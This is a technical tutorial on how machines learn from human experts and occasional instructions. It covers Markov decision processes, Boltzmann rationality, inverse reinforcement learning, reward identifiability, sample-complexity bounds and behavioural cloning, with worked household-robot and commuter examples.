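# Learning from an expert by modelling the expert, and learning from occasional human instructions

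## The two approaches and the concepts they use

A machine that acts, such as a robot or a software agent, needs some specification of what it should do. Engineers often write a reward function, which scores states or actions, and let the machine search by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. This is called reinforcement learning. But good reward functions are hard to write. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) warns that a machine can exploit a badly designed reward in ways nobody wanted, and that letting a robot explore freely can be costly or unsafe. A machine can also learn about the task from people.

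A learner can learn from a person in two ways. In expert modelling, it watches someone who already does the task (the expert) and estimates their goals, how they choose actions, or their effect on the world. With occasional input, a person sometimes gives the learner an instruction, an evaluation, a correction or a short demonstration, which the learner uses without trying to infer the reasons behind it. A mentor is a person the learner can ask for help while it acts. Both approaches use the same few mathematical ideas, which one small example can introduce.

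### A household robot as a Markov decision process

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that learns household chores while its engineers move it from simulation to practice environments to real houses, and step in before it damages something. Suppose this robot has to clear a dirty mug from a table. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The numbers in this example are invented.

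- The states are the situations that can arise: the mug is on the table, halfway across the kitchen, in the dishwasher, or in pieces on the floor.
- The actions are what the robot can do. It can carry the mug quickly or carefully.
- The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Quick carrying takes one step and breaks the mug 10% of the time. Careful carrying takes two steps and never breaks it.
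- The reward function R(s, a) scores what happens: +10 when the mug reaches the dishwasher, −20 when it breaks, 0 otherwise. Where the outcome is a matter of chance, R(s, a) is the average.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A reward that arrives one step later is worth γ times as much. Here γ is 0.9.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

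A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, V, is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The Q-value of an action is the same quantity for a robot that takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Each defines the other:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

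$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

For the mug on the table, quick carrying has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Careful carrying gives no reward on the first step and 10 on the second, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot chooses between them with equal probability, the state has a value of 8. The optimal policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it carries the mug carefully and the state has a value of 9. With a discount factor of 0.6, careful carrying would have a Q-value of 6, and the optimal policy would carry the mug quickly.

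### Boltzmann rationality

Now let the robot's owner carry the mugs while the robot watches. If the owner always took the best action, each choice would say a good deal about what the owner cares about. But people slip, get distracted and misjudge. To learn anything from their behaviour, the robot needs a human model, a rule for how a person's goals produce their behaviour. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality:

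$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}$$

The numerator grows with the value of the action, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the person comes close to always choosing the best one. The probabilities also depend on how much the options differ in value, so the formula predicts that the person will often make mistakes that lose little value but rarely make ones that lose a lot.

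Reinforcement learning also uses the formula as a rule for the learner's own choices. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) presents it as one way for an agent to pick actions from its Q-values. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) includes a temperature that controls how much the agent explores; a high temperature corresponds to a low β. A human model uses the same formula to describe the person's choices. Gammelli and colleagues give a similar formula for experts, in which the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions rises exponentially with its total reward.

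β determines how much the robot learns from what it sees. Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether the owner minds breakages as much as in the reward above (−20) or not at all (0). If the owner does not mind, quick and careful carrying both have a Q-value of 9, so the owner is equally likely to do either. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief after a single observation.

| β | Chance that an owner who minds breakages carries carefully | Belief that the owner minds, after one careful carry | Belief that the owner minds, after one quick carry |
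|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 1 | 88% | 64% | 19% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 67% | 0.5% |

The right-hand column is worrying. If a robot that assumes β = 3 sees its owner hurry once, perhaps because the phone rang, it becomes almost certain that the owner does not care about broken mugs, whereas a robot that assumes β = 1 remains uncertain. A robot that overrates a person's reliability mistakes their slips for preferences. Underrating reliability is safer in this example, but a robot that assumes β = 0 would learn nothing from watching, even over years.

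Boltzmann rationality also covers only random mistakes. An owner might hate breakages but never have realised how often hurrying causes them, and hurry four times out of five. No β fits this person, because with two options the formula never gives the worse one more than a 50% chance. A robot that keeps the formula has to explain the hurrying some other way, most obviously by concluding that the owner doesn't mind breakages. A mismatch between the assumed human model and the real person is called misspecification.

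### What the learner stores about the person

The two approaches differ most clearly in what the learner keeps. In the full form of expert modelling, it keeps a human model that links goals to behaviour, and its current estimate of the goals. With occasional input, it may keep only the signal, which is the reply the person gave in a particular situation.

Abel and colleagues give the second idea a precise form. Their setting has an environment, which is an MDP; an agent, which takes in states and rewards and puts out actions; and a human, whom they write as a function

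$$H : X_{\text{in}} \to X_{\text{out}}$$

The input might be the history so far plus an action that the agent proposes. The output might be the same action, if the human accepts it, or a different one. The function can have a memory and can be random, so the same question may get different replies. A program sits between the agent and the environment and decides when to call on the human and what to do with the reply. This set-up doesn't represent what the human wants, and assumes only that the human knows roughly how the replies will be used and honestly tries to help.

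The same program can work with very different learning algorithms because it doesn't rely on the agent's inner workings. It can also work with very different humans. In their experiments, Abel and colleagues replaced the live human with a program that someone familiar with the task had written, since a real person would have had far too much work to do. They acknowledge that an agent in such a scheme cannot ask the human informative questions and may have no faithful model of how the human comes up with advice. They also note that the human cannot tailor advice to an agent whose inner workings are hidden.

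Suppose the kitchen robot proposes to carry the mug quickly and the owner answers "carefully". A robot that stores only the signal records that answer for mugs on that table. A robot with a human model takes it as evidence that the owner minds breakages. The owner then puts down a carpet, so that quick carrying breaks only one mug in a hundred. The expected reward for quick carrying is now 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7, compared with 9 for careful carrying. The robot that has estimated the owner's reward function can work this out and speed up, while the other keeps carrying mugs slowly until somebody tells it to stop.

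The modelling robot applies its conclusions about its owner to new situations, so its errors also spread further. If it wrongly infers that its owner doesn't mind breakages, it will rush with the wine glasses as well. A wrong entry about one mug does less damage, as long as the learner applies it only to that mug. Most practical learners generalise from the signals they store, so they are only partly protected.

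A demonstration can serve either approach. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual data as a list of states, each paired with the action the expert took there. One method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict the actions from the states. Another, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), looks for a reward function that would explain the actions. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a robot that must drive across a city quickly and has some example routes from an expert. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it would then have no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot could learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and look for such roads anywhere in the city.

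The two approaches differ in how they use data, so knowing that a system "learns from demonstrations" is not enough to tell which approach it takes. If a learner asks what to do in the middle of a drive, a mentor could supply the same situation-action pair that a demonstration would record, and the learner could store it only as the answer for that intersection. Similarly, a learner can treat a spoken "no" as a bare signal or as evidence about what the speaker wants.

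Behavioural cloning is a borderline case. It is a form of expert modelling because it estimates the expert's policy, but it contains no human model in the sense above because it does not connect the expert's actions to a goal.

### Where the two approaches came from

The idea of telling a machine what to do in ordinary terms is nearly as old as the field. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program named the advice taker. An MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky lists the paper as a talk at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. According to the paper, the program's main advantage would be that a person could improve its behaviour just by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. Learning from experience would come later, since a program that is to learn something "must first be capable of being told it".

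McCarthy's proposal was more ambitious than a store of replies. He observed that programmers instruct computers mostly in imperatives, whereas people instruct each other mostly by describing the situation and adding a few words about what they want. Imperatives are quicker to carry out and assume no prior knowledge, while descriptions let the listener draw further conclusions from what it already knows. The advice taker was to accept both, so it would have had access to its user's goals, but only because the user had stated them. Najar and Chetouani trace later work on advice back to this proposal. By their account, the first advice-taking system to be implemented was a card-playing program from 1981, whose users gave it concepts, rules and rules of thumb as computer code.

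Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer goals that nobody has stated, in 1998, four decades after McCarthy's work. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Russell suggested that it could provide computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour and gave three algorithms for it. They wanted to use it to acquire a skill from someone who has it, and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also encountered the difficulty that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

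A policy is enough to act on, but Arora and Doshi argue for recovering the reward function because it transfers better. A small change in the environment, such as a different amount of noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward function intact. The carpet in the kitchen is such a change. Their argument depends on the learner having recovered the right reward function and being able to plan with it in the new conditions.

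### Four questions for comparing methods

Methods of both kinds differ in many technical details. Four questions cover the differences that matter most to someone who has to rely on one of these methods.

1. **How does the method represent the person?** The answer may be a reward function with a value of β attached, a policy, or nothing beyond a record of replies.
2. **What data does it need?** Some methods need complete demonstrations from someone who can do the task well. Others need only an occasional judgement, which a less skilled person may be able to give. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who often cannot perform at the athlete's level and still gives useful feedback.
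3. **How rational does it assume the person to be?** Ng and Russell started from optimal behaviour. Boltzmann rationality allows for random slips. A method without any human model can still assume a lot, because a learner that simply obeys an instruction is acting as if the instruction were right.
4. **What happens when the person errs?** The mistake may stay in one situation, spread to every situation in which the learner applies the same estimate of the person's goals, or wash out as more data comes in. Random slips can wash out in this way. The owner who misjudges the risk of hurrying will go on hurrying, and more observations will only make the robot surer of the wrong conclusion.

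## Inferring an expert's reward function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a set of demonstrations and a model of the world in which the expert acted, in the form of an MDP with the reward function missing. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a template that many methods follow:

1. Choose a form for the reward function, such as a weighted sum of features, and start with a guess at the weights.
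2. Solve the MDP with the guessed reward, to find out how someone with that reward would behave.
3. Compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, and change the guess to bring the two closer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the match is good enough.

The learner can then use the policy from the final round, or keep the reward function and train a new policy somewhere else. Step 2 takes most of the computing time because the learner has to solve the MDP again in every round, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation.

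### A commuter with two routes

Suppose a commuter drives to work by route A on 8 days out of 10 and by route B on the other 2. Either choice leads straight to the office, so the Q-value of a route is just its reward. Under Boltzmann rationality, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the gap between the rewards:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\big(\beta\,(R_A - R_B)\big) = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_A - R_B = \frac{\ln 4}{\beta}$$

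At β = 1 the gap is 1.39, and at β = 2 it is 0.69.

The loop in the template reaches the same answer by repeated adjustment. With β = 1 and an initial gap of 0, the learner predicts that the commuter takes route A on 50% of days. The commuter takes it on 80%, so the gap has to grow. If the learner adds four times the shortfall to the gap in each round, the gap rises to 1.2 (a prediction of 77%), then to 1.33 (79%), and settles at 1.39 (80%).

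The data determine only the product of β and the gap. A commuter who has a strong preference but chooses carelessly may take route A on 8 days in 10, and so may one who has a weak preference but chooses carefully. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of next week's commute, but it matters when the learner has to weigh the inferred preference against something that already has a score. For example, the city might introduce a toll on route A, when the learner's designers have already given tolls of that size a reward of −1.

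| Assumed β | Inferred advantage of route A | Route the learner picks once A has a toll |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | A |
| 1 | 1.39 | A |
| 2 | 0.69 | B |
| 4 | 0.35 | B |

The four learners have seen the same ten days and disagree only because their designers assumed different levels of rationality.

### Constraints from an optimal expert

The earliest IRL algorithms assumed an expert who makes no mistakes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Let the reward depend only on the state. Let P\* be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert's action is taken in every state, and P_a the matrix when action a is taken instead. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts the derivation from the fact that an optimal action must lead, on average, to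 states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. That gives P\*V ≥ P_aV. The values follow from the reward, since V = R + γP\*V and therefore V = (I − γP\*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Putting the two together gives

$$(P_{*} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{*})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a,$$

with one inequality for each state. A reward function explains the expert's policy exactly when it satisfies all of them.

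Unfortunately, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them too. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the candidates, which a computer can solve as a linear program:

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne a_{*}(s)} \Big[(P_{*}(s) - P_a(s))(I - \gamma P_{*})^{-1}R\Big] - \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1 \qquad \text{with } |R(s)| \le R_{\max}$$

Here a\*(s) is the expert's action in state s, and P(s) is the row of the matrix for that state. The first term favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best one by a wide margin. The second favours small rewards, and λ sets how strongly. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the cap stops the rewards from growing without limit, and the penalty on size encourages a reward function that is zero in most states. These are sensible tie-breakers, but they come from the designer, and the expert's behaviour gives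 no reason to prefer wide margins.

The commuter doesn't fit this approach well. An optimal driver who sometimes takes A and sometimes B must value them equally, so the constraints force the gap to zero even though the commuter took A four times as often as B. If the learner simplifies the record to "takes route A", any gap of zero or more satisfies the constraints, and the size of the inferred gap depends on the cap and the penalty.

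### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. They could drive competently themselves, but did not believe they could write down how a good driver trades off speed, following distance and choice of lane. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. The features might record whether the car has just hit another one, or which lane it is in. The value of a policy then depends only on its feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect to collect:

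$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big], \qquad V^{\pi} = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, then for any weights of length at most 1

$$|\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E\rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The learner therefore doesn't need to know the weights. If it collides as rarely as the expert and spends as much time in each lane, it will score about as well as the expert, however the expert weighted these things.

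The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a policy that is optimal for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The learner then picks one of the collected policies at random at the start of each run. With suitable probabilities, this mixture comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. For the commuter, the mixture is 80% a policy that always takes A and 20% one that always takes B. It reproduces the commuter's behaviour, but we can't tell from it how much better A is.

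This method assumes less about the expert, who only has to be trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding". However, it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the expert, so a learner that watches a poor driver may drive poorly too. Gammelli and colleagues also point out that when the expert is imperfect, there may be no weights under which the expert beats every other policy, and the algorithm may then return weights of zero. A later variant, maximum margin planning, avoids this by allowing some violations of the margin but penalising them.

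To test the method, one author drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. After 30 rounds, the experimenters looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each style. In the careful style, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right-hand lane and the learned policy spent 60.4%. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. The learned weights generally made sense. One exception was the style in which the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weights strongly favoured the middle lane, but they also put a very small positive value on collisions, to which the driver had been indifferent. The policy still matched the driver closely, as the theory predicts, because the guarantee covers the policy's performance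 and not the weights.

### Putting probabilities on rewards and on behaviour

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps many candidate rewards and gives each a probability. With the demonstrations written as D, and in the notation used here, the formula in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a;R))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,b;R))}$$

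P(R) is the learner's belief before it sees any data, and Q\*(s, a; R) is the Q-value of an action under the best policy for reward R. The method assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. Suppose the learner starts out thinking the commuter's gap is equally likely to be 0, 1.39 or 3, and assumes β = 1. After ten days with eight trips on route A, it gives these gaps probabilities of 11%, 73% and 17%. After a hundred days with eighty such trips, it is practically certain of 1.39. In realistic problems the candidate rewards form a continuum, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm samples from the posterior distribution by taking a random walk through the space of rewards. Each new candidate requires the Q-values of another MDP.

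This improves on a single best guess because it also measures the learner's uncertainty. After ten days, the learner still assigns an 11% probability to the commuter not minding which route they take. But this uncertainty covers only the reward, so if the assumed β is wrong, the learner will assign high probability to the wrong gap after a hundred days.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the probabilities on the expert's behaviour. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. Their method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random distribution that still matches. In a world without chance events, it has the form

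$$p(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)}$$

where f(τ) is the discounted total of the features along trajectory τ, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. If chance plays a part, the formula also multiplies in the transition probabilities. The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. To do so it moves the weights in the direction of the difference between the expert's average features and those the current weights predict, just as the commuter's gap grew in proportion to the shortfall.

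For the commuter, this gives a gap of ln 4. The method amounts to Boltzmann rationality over whole trajectories with β fixed at 1, so it gives a more reliable expert larger weights.

One drawback is that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Later versions work one action at a time. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to the entropy of the policy divided by β. The best policy is then

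$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big),$$

where Q and V include future bonuses. This entropy-regularised expert is the usual starting point for recent theory.

Ziebart and colleagues had real drivers in mind, whose recorded behaviour is noisy and imperfect. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), they trained a model of route preferences on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. It could predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, or the destination from the first part of a trip. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a much larger application of the approach in Google Maps, which learned a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published real-world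 use of IRL.

Rawat and Rust also show that economists arrived at nearly the same formula by assuming that the person chooses optimally but knows things the observer can't see. For example, the commuter may have had a parcel to collect on the two days with route B. On this reading, the choices look random only because the observer lacks information, and those trips weren't mistakes. Both readings give the same choice probabilities, so the learner can't tell from the routes alone which is right.

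### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even if the expert is optimal and the learner is given the expert's entire policy, the learner can't recover the reward function, for at least three reasons.

The first is scale, since doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy and leaves the best one unchanged. Doubling the rewards would also make a Boltzmann-rational expert more consistent, but halving β cancels this effect.

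A constant added to the reward also can't be inferred from demonstrations. If every state gives an extra 5 per step forever, all policies gain the same amount. (This fails if some policies end the task sooner, since they would collect the extra reward fewer times.) In the extreme case, a reward that is constant everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert.

The third reason, potential-based shaping, causes the most trouble. Suppose the household robot watches an owner who carries mugs carefully. The owner's true reward is 10 when the mug reaches the dishwasher, which takes two careful steps. An alternative reward gives 4.5 for the first careful step and 5 for the second. With the discount factor of 0.9, careful carrying is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the alternative, the same as under the true reward. Quick carrying is worth 7 under both, so the robot could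 not tell the two rewards apart however long it watched the owner in this kitchen.

The general recipe is to assign any number Φ(s) to each state and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it one step later, so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Setting Φ to 5 for the halfway state and 0 for every other state produces the rival reward above.

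Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem that describes all the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised expert. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one such reward:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

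Even if the learner knows the policy perfectly and knows β, it can freely choose one number for every state. In a world with a thousand states, the demonstrations therefore don't determine a thousand of the numbers the learner needs to choose.

This freedom can do harm only when something changes. Suppose a drawer now blocks the careful path, so that the first careful step fails nine times out of ten and leaves the robot at the table. Under the true reward, trying until it works is worth about 4.7, so the robot should carry the mug quickly, for 7. If the robot has learned the rival reward as a score for actions, it receives 4.5 for every attempt, even when the attempt fails. Trying is then worth about 26, so the robot will keep trying the blocked path. This happens because the learner used the old transition probabilities to attach the 4.5 to the action. If it had attached the 4.5 to arriving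 halfway, the two rewards would still agree.

Shaping also makes it hard to measure whether IRL has worked, because comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number would penalise harmless differences. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends comparing the value of the learned policy with that of the expert's policy, both under the true reward. Researchers can do this only in tests where they know the true reward.

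### What a second environment or expert adds

The robot could tell the two rewards apart if it could watch the owner in the blocked kitchen. An owner with the true reward would start to hurry, while one with the rival reward would keep trying the careful path. Watching a less patient person in the original kitchen would also work. With a discount factor of 0.6, careful carrying is worth 6 under the true reward, so that person would hurry. Under the rival reward it is worth 4.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.5, so they would carry carefully.

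Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved more generally that demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert can determine the reward up to a constant if they are given under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Rolland and colleagues gave a test that a computer can run to check whether two environments differ enough. The formula for r(s, a) must give the same reward in both environments, each with its own unknown v, so setting the two versions equal gives a system of linear equations with two unknowns for every state. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns.

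In their experiments, all 100 randomly generated pairs of 18-state environments passed the test, as did a pair of 100-square grid worlds that differed only in how often a move went astray. The test assumes that both experts share the same reward and that the learner knows β and the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues also give a version for estimated transition probabilities, because small errors in the estimates can make the simple test misleading. They suggest that the data could come from a single expert whose surroundings change over time, which is easier to arrange than a second expert with identical goals.

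A learner can't infer some rewards, however many experts it watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any world in which something, such as the weather, follows its own course regardless of what the expert does. A commuter who loves sunshine and one who is indifferent to it may drive the same way, because neither can change the weather.

But the learner may not need that part of the reward. In a grid world with wind, demonstrations from four experts who had faced different winds did not fully determine the reward, and further experts added nothing. The recovered reward was still good enough to train an optimal policy for a new pattern of wind. Knowing the right features can help even more. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, observing two environments gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations the test required. Once the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of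 sales, remaining capital and new investment, it could recover the weights exactly.

### How many demonstrations a learner needs

The number of features matters for data as well. Abbeel and Ng proved that, for k features, a tolerance of ε and a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to observe

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. The number of states does not appear, so a huge world with few relevant features needs no more demonstrations than a small one. The figures can still be daunting. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible value, the formula asks for about 12,000 demonstrations. Halving the tolerance quadruples that.

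This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer demonstrations can be enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each, where 30% of moves went wrong. It came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Copying the expert's action in squares the expert had visited, and moving at random elsewhere, took far more demonstrations. In the driving simulator, one two-minute demonstration per style was enough.

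*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives tighter guarantees for entropy-regularised IRL with rewards that are linear in known features. The guarantees cover two errors. The first is the squared error in the reward weights, which counts an error more heavily the more it affects behaviour. The second is the excess error, meaning the mismatch between the expert's and the learner's trajectories beyond what the best available reward would leave. Both fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, whereas earlier guarantees for IRL had the excess error falling only as 1/√n. Cutting the guaranteed excess error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many.

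For the commuter, at β = 1, the squared error in the estimated gap after n days is roughly 1/(0.8 × 0.2 × n). The typical error is the square root of this, about 0.8 after 10 days, 0.25 after 100 and 0.08 after 1,000. Ten days of choices suggest that the commuter prefers route A, but leave the strength of that preference very uncertain.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights if the world has no chance events and the expert fits the model. Unlike an earlier result on recovering the weights, theirs doesn't require the expert to have visited every part of the world. It does assume that different weights lead to different behaviour, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity described above. If no reward in the chosen family fits the expert, the learner still approaches the best-fitting reward at the same rate, but more demonstrations can't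 remove the remaining mismatch. The work is purely theoretical, and they say that experiments are still needed to show how the rates carry over to practical problems.

### Learning goals and learning actions

Their paper also has a result that complicates the usual contrast between IRL and behavioural cloning, which learns the expert's actions directly. It concerns min-max IRL, the form behind several modern algorithms:

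$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\; \Big[\,V_r(\pi) - V_r(\text{expert}) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}H(\pi)\Big]$$

Here V_r is the expected total reward under r, and H(π) is the expected total entropy of the policy. The inner step finds the best policy for each candidate reward. The outer step then picks the reward under which the expert falls least short of that policy.

Cloning usually works by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with unlimited data, min-max IRL is the same problem as maximum likelihood over the policies that the candidate rewards produce. With a finite number of demonstrations, the two problems are still the same if the world has no chance events. If it does, lucky and unlucky transitions in the data make them differ. The min-max problem is then still convex, so an optimizer can't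 get stuck in a false minimum, but the maximum-likelihood problem generally isn't convex.

The equivalence also runs the other way. Fitting a family of policies by maximum likelihood, as cloning does, is the same as min-max IRL with rewards of the form

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

and this holds for finite data even when chance plays a part. This reward gives a high score to whatever the expert usually does. It is also the case v = 0 in the formula that describes all the rewards fitting a policy.

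So running an IRL algorithm isn't enough for a learner to discover goals. IRL and cloning can fit the data with the same calculation, and they differ in which explanations the designer allows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving aside how much computation each needs, IRL is preferable when a simple reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to write down directly. For example, three weights, for time, tolls and turns, might explain a driver's choices at ten thousand intersections. Cloning is preferable when the policy is simple but no reward in the chosen family would produce it. If the reward and the policy are equally simple and both fit, the two methods need about the same amount of data.

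The difference shows when the environment changes. A learner that takes the log-probability reward into a new environment will behave exactly as before, because under that reward every state has a value of zero whatever the transitions are, so planning ahead changes nothing. In effect, it has copied the expert's policy. To adapt, it needs a way to rule out such rewards. Demonstrations from a second environment can do this, and so can limiting the features that the reward depends on. If the kitchen robot can give scores only for a mug in the dishwasher and a mug in pieces, it can't learn to value the first careful step for its own sake. But if the list of features leaves out something the expert cares about, the learner will try to explain the behaviour with the features it has.

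If the inferred reward is right, it can be used to predict how people would behave under conditions that past data don't cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had changed so little that past data could not show directly how people would respond to a lower one. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. They could not have found this with a model that only predicted what Danes do under the existing tax.

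## Copying an expert, and using an expert to speed up one's own learning

Inferring a reward function is useful when conditions change. If they stay the same, a learner can copy the expert without one. A learner can also pursue its own reward and watch the expert only to learn how the world works.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning usually fits a policy to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood. With the recorded states and actions written as D, this means searching a family of policies for the one with the lowest logarithmic loss:

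$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

A step adds 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gave the action a probability of 10%. For the commuter who takes route A on 8 days out of 10, the loss is lowest when the policy takes route A with a probability of 80%. Calculating the loss requires neither a reward function nor a model of the world.

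When a learner acts, its mistakes affect what it sees next, unlike in ordinary prediction, where a mistake on one example has no effect on the next. A driving policy that drifts towards the kerb will next have to act on the view from near the kerb, which a good driver's records may not contain, so it is more likely to go wrong again.

Suppose a policy earns 1 point for every step it stays on the expert's route, and has a 0.1% chance at each step of leaving the route for good. Over 100 steps it loses about 5 points on average. Over 200 steps it loses about 19, because in a longer task the policy is more likely to leave the route and loses more points on average when it does. If it could return to the route right after each mistake, it would lose only 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

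Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate the older theory of this effect before revising it. Let H be the number of steps in the task, R the largest total reward that a run can earn, n the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies in the family. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with the expert. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the older bound on regret is

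$$RH \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals H and the bound grows with H². A task twice as long then needs four times as many demonstrations for the same regret. This was a strong argument for interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the expert says what to do in the states the learner has reached.

For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss achieves

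$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where J is the expected total reward. The factor H has gone. With a million candidate policies and a 5% chance of failure, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the regret below a tenth of R, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a point, R still grows with H, but the regret now grows in proportion to H instead of H².

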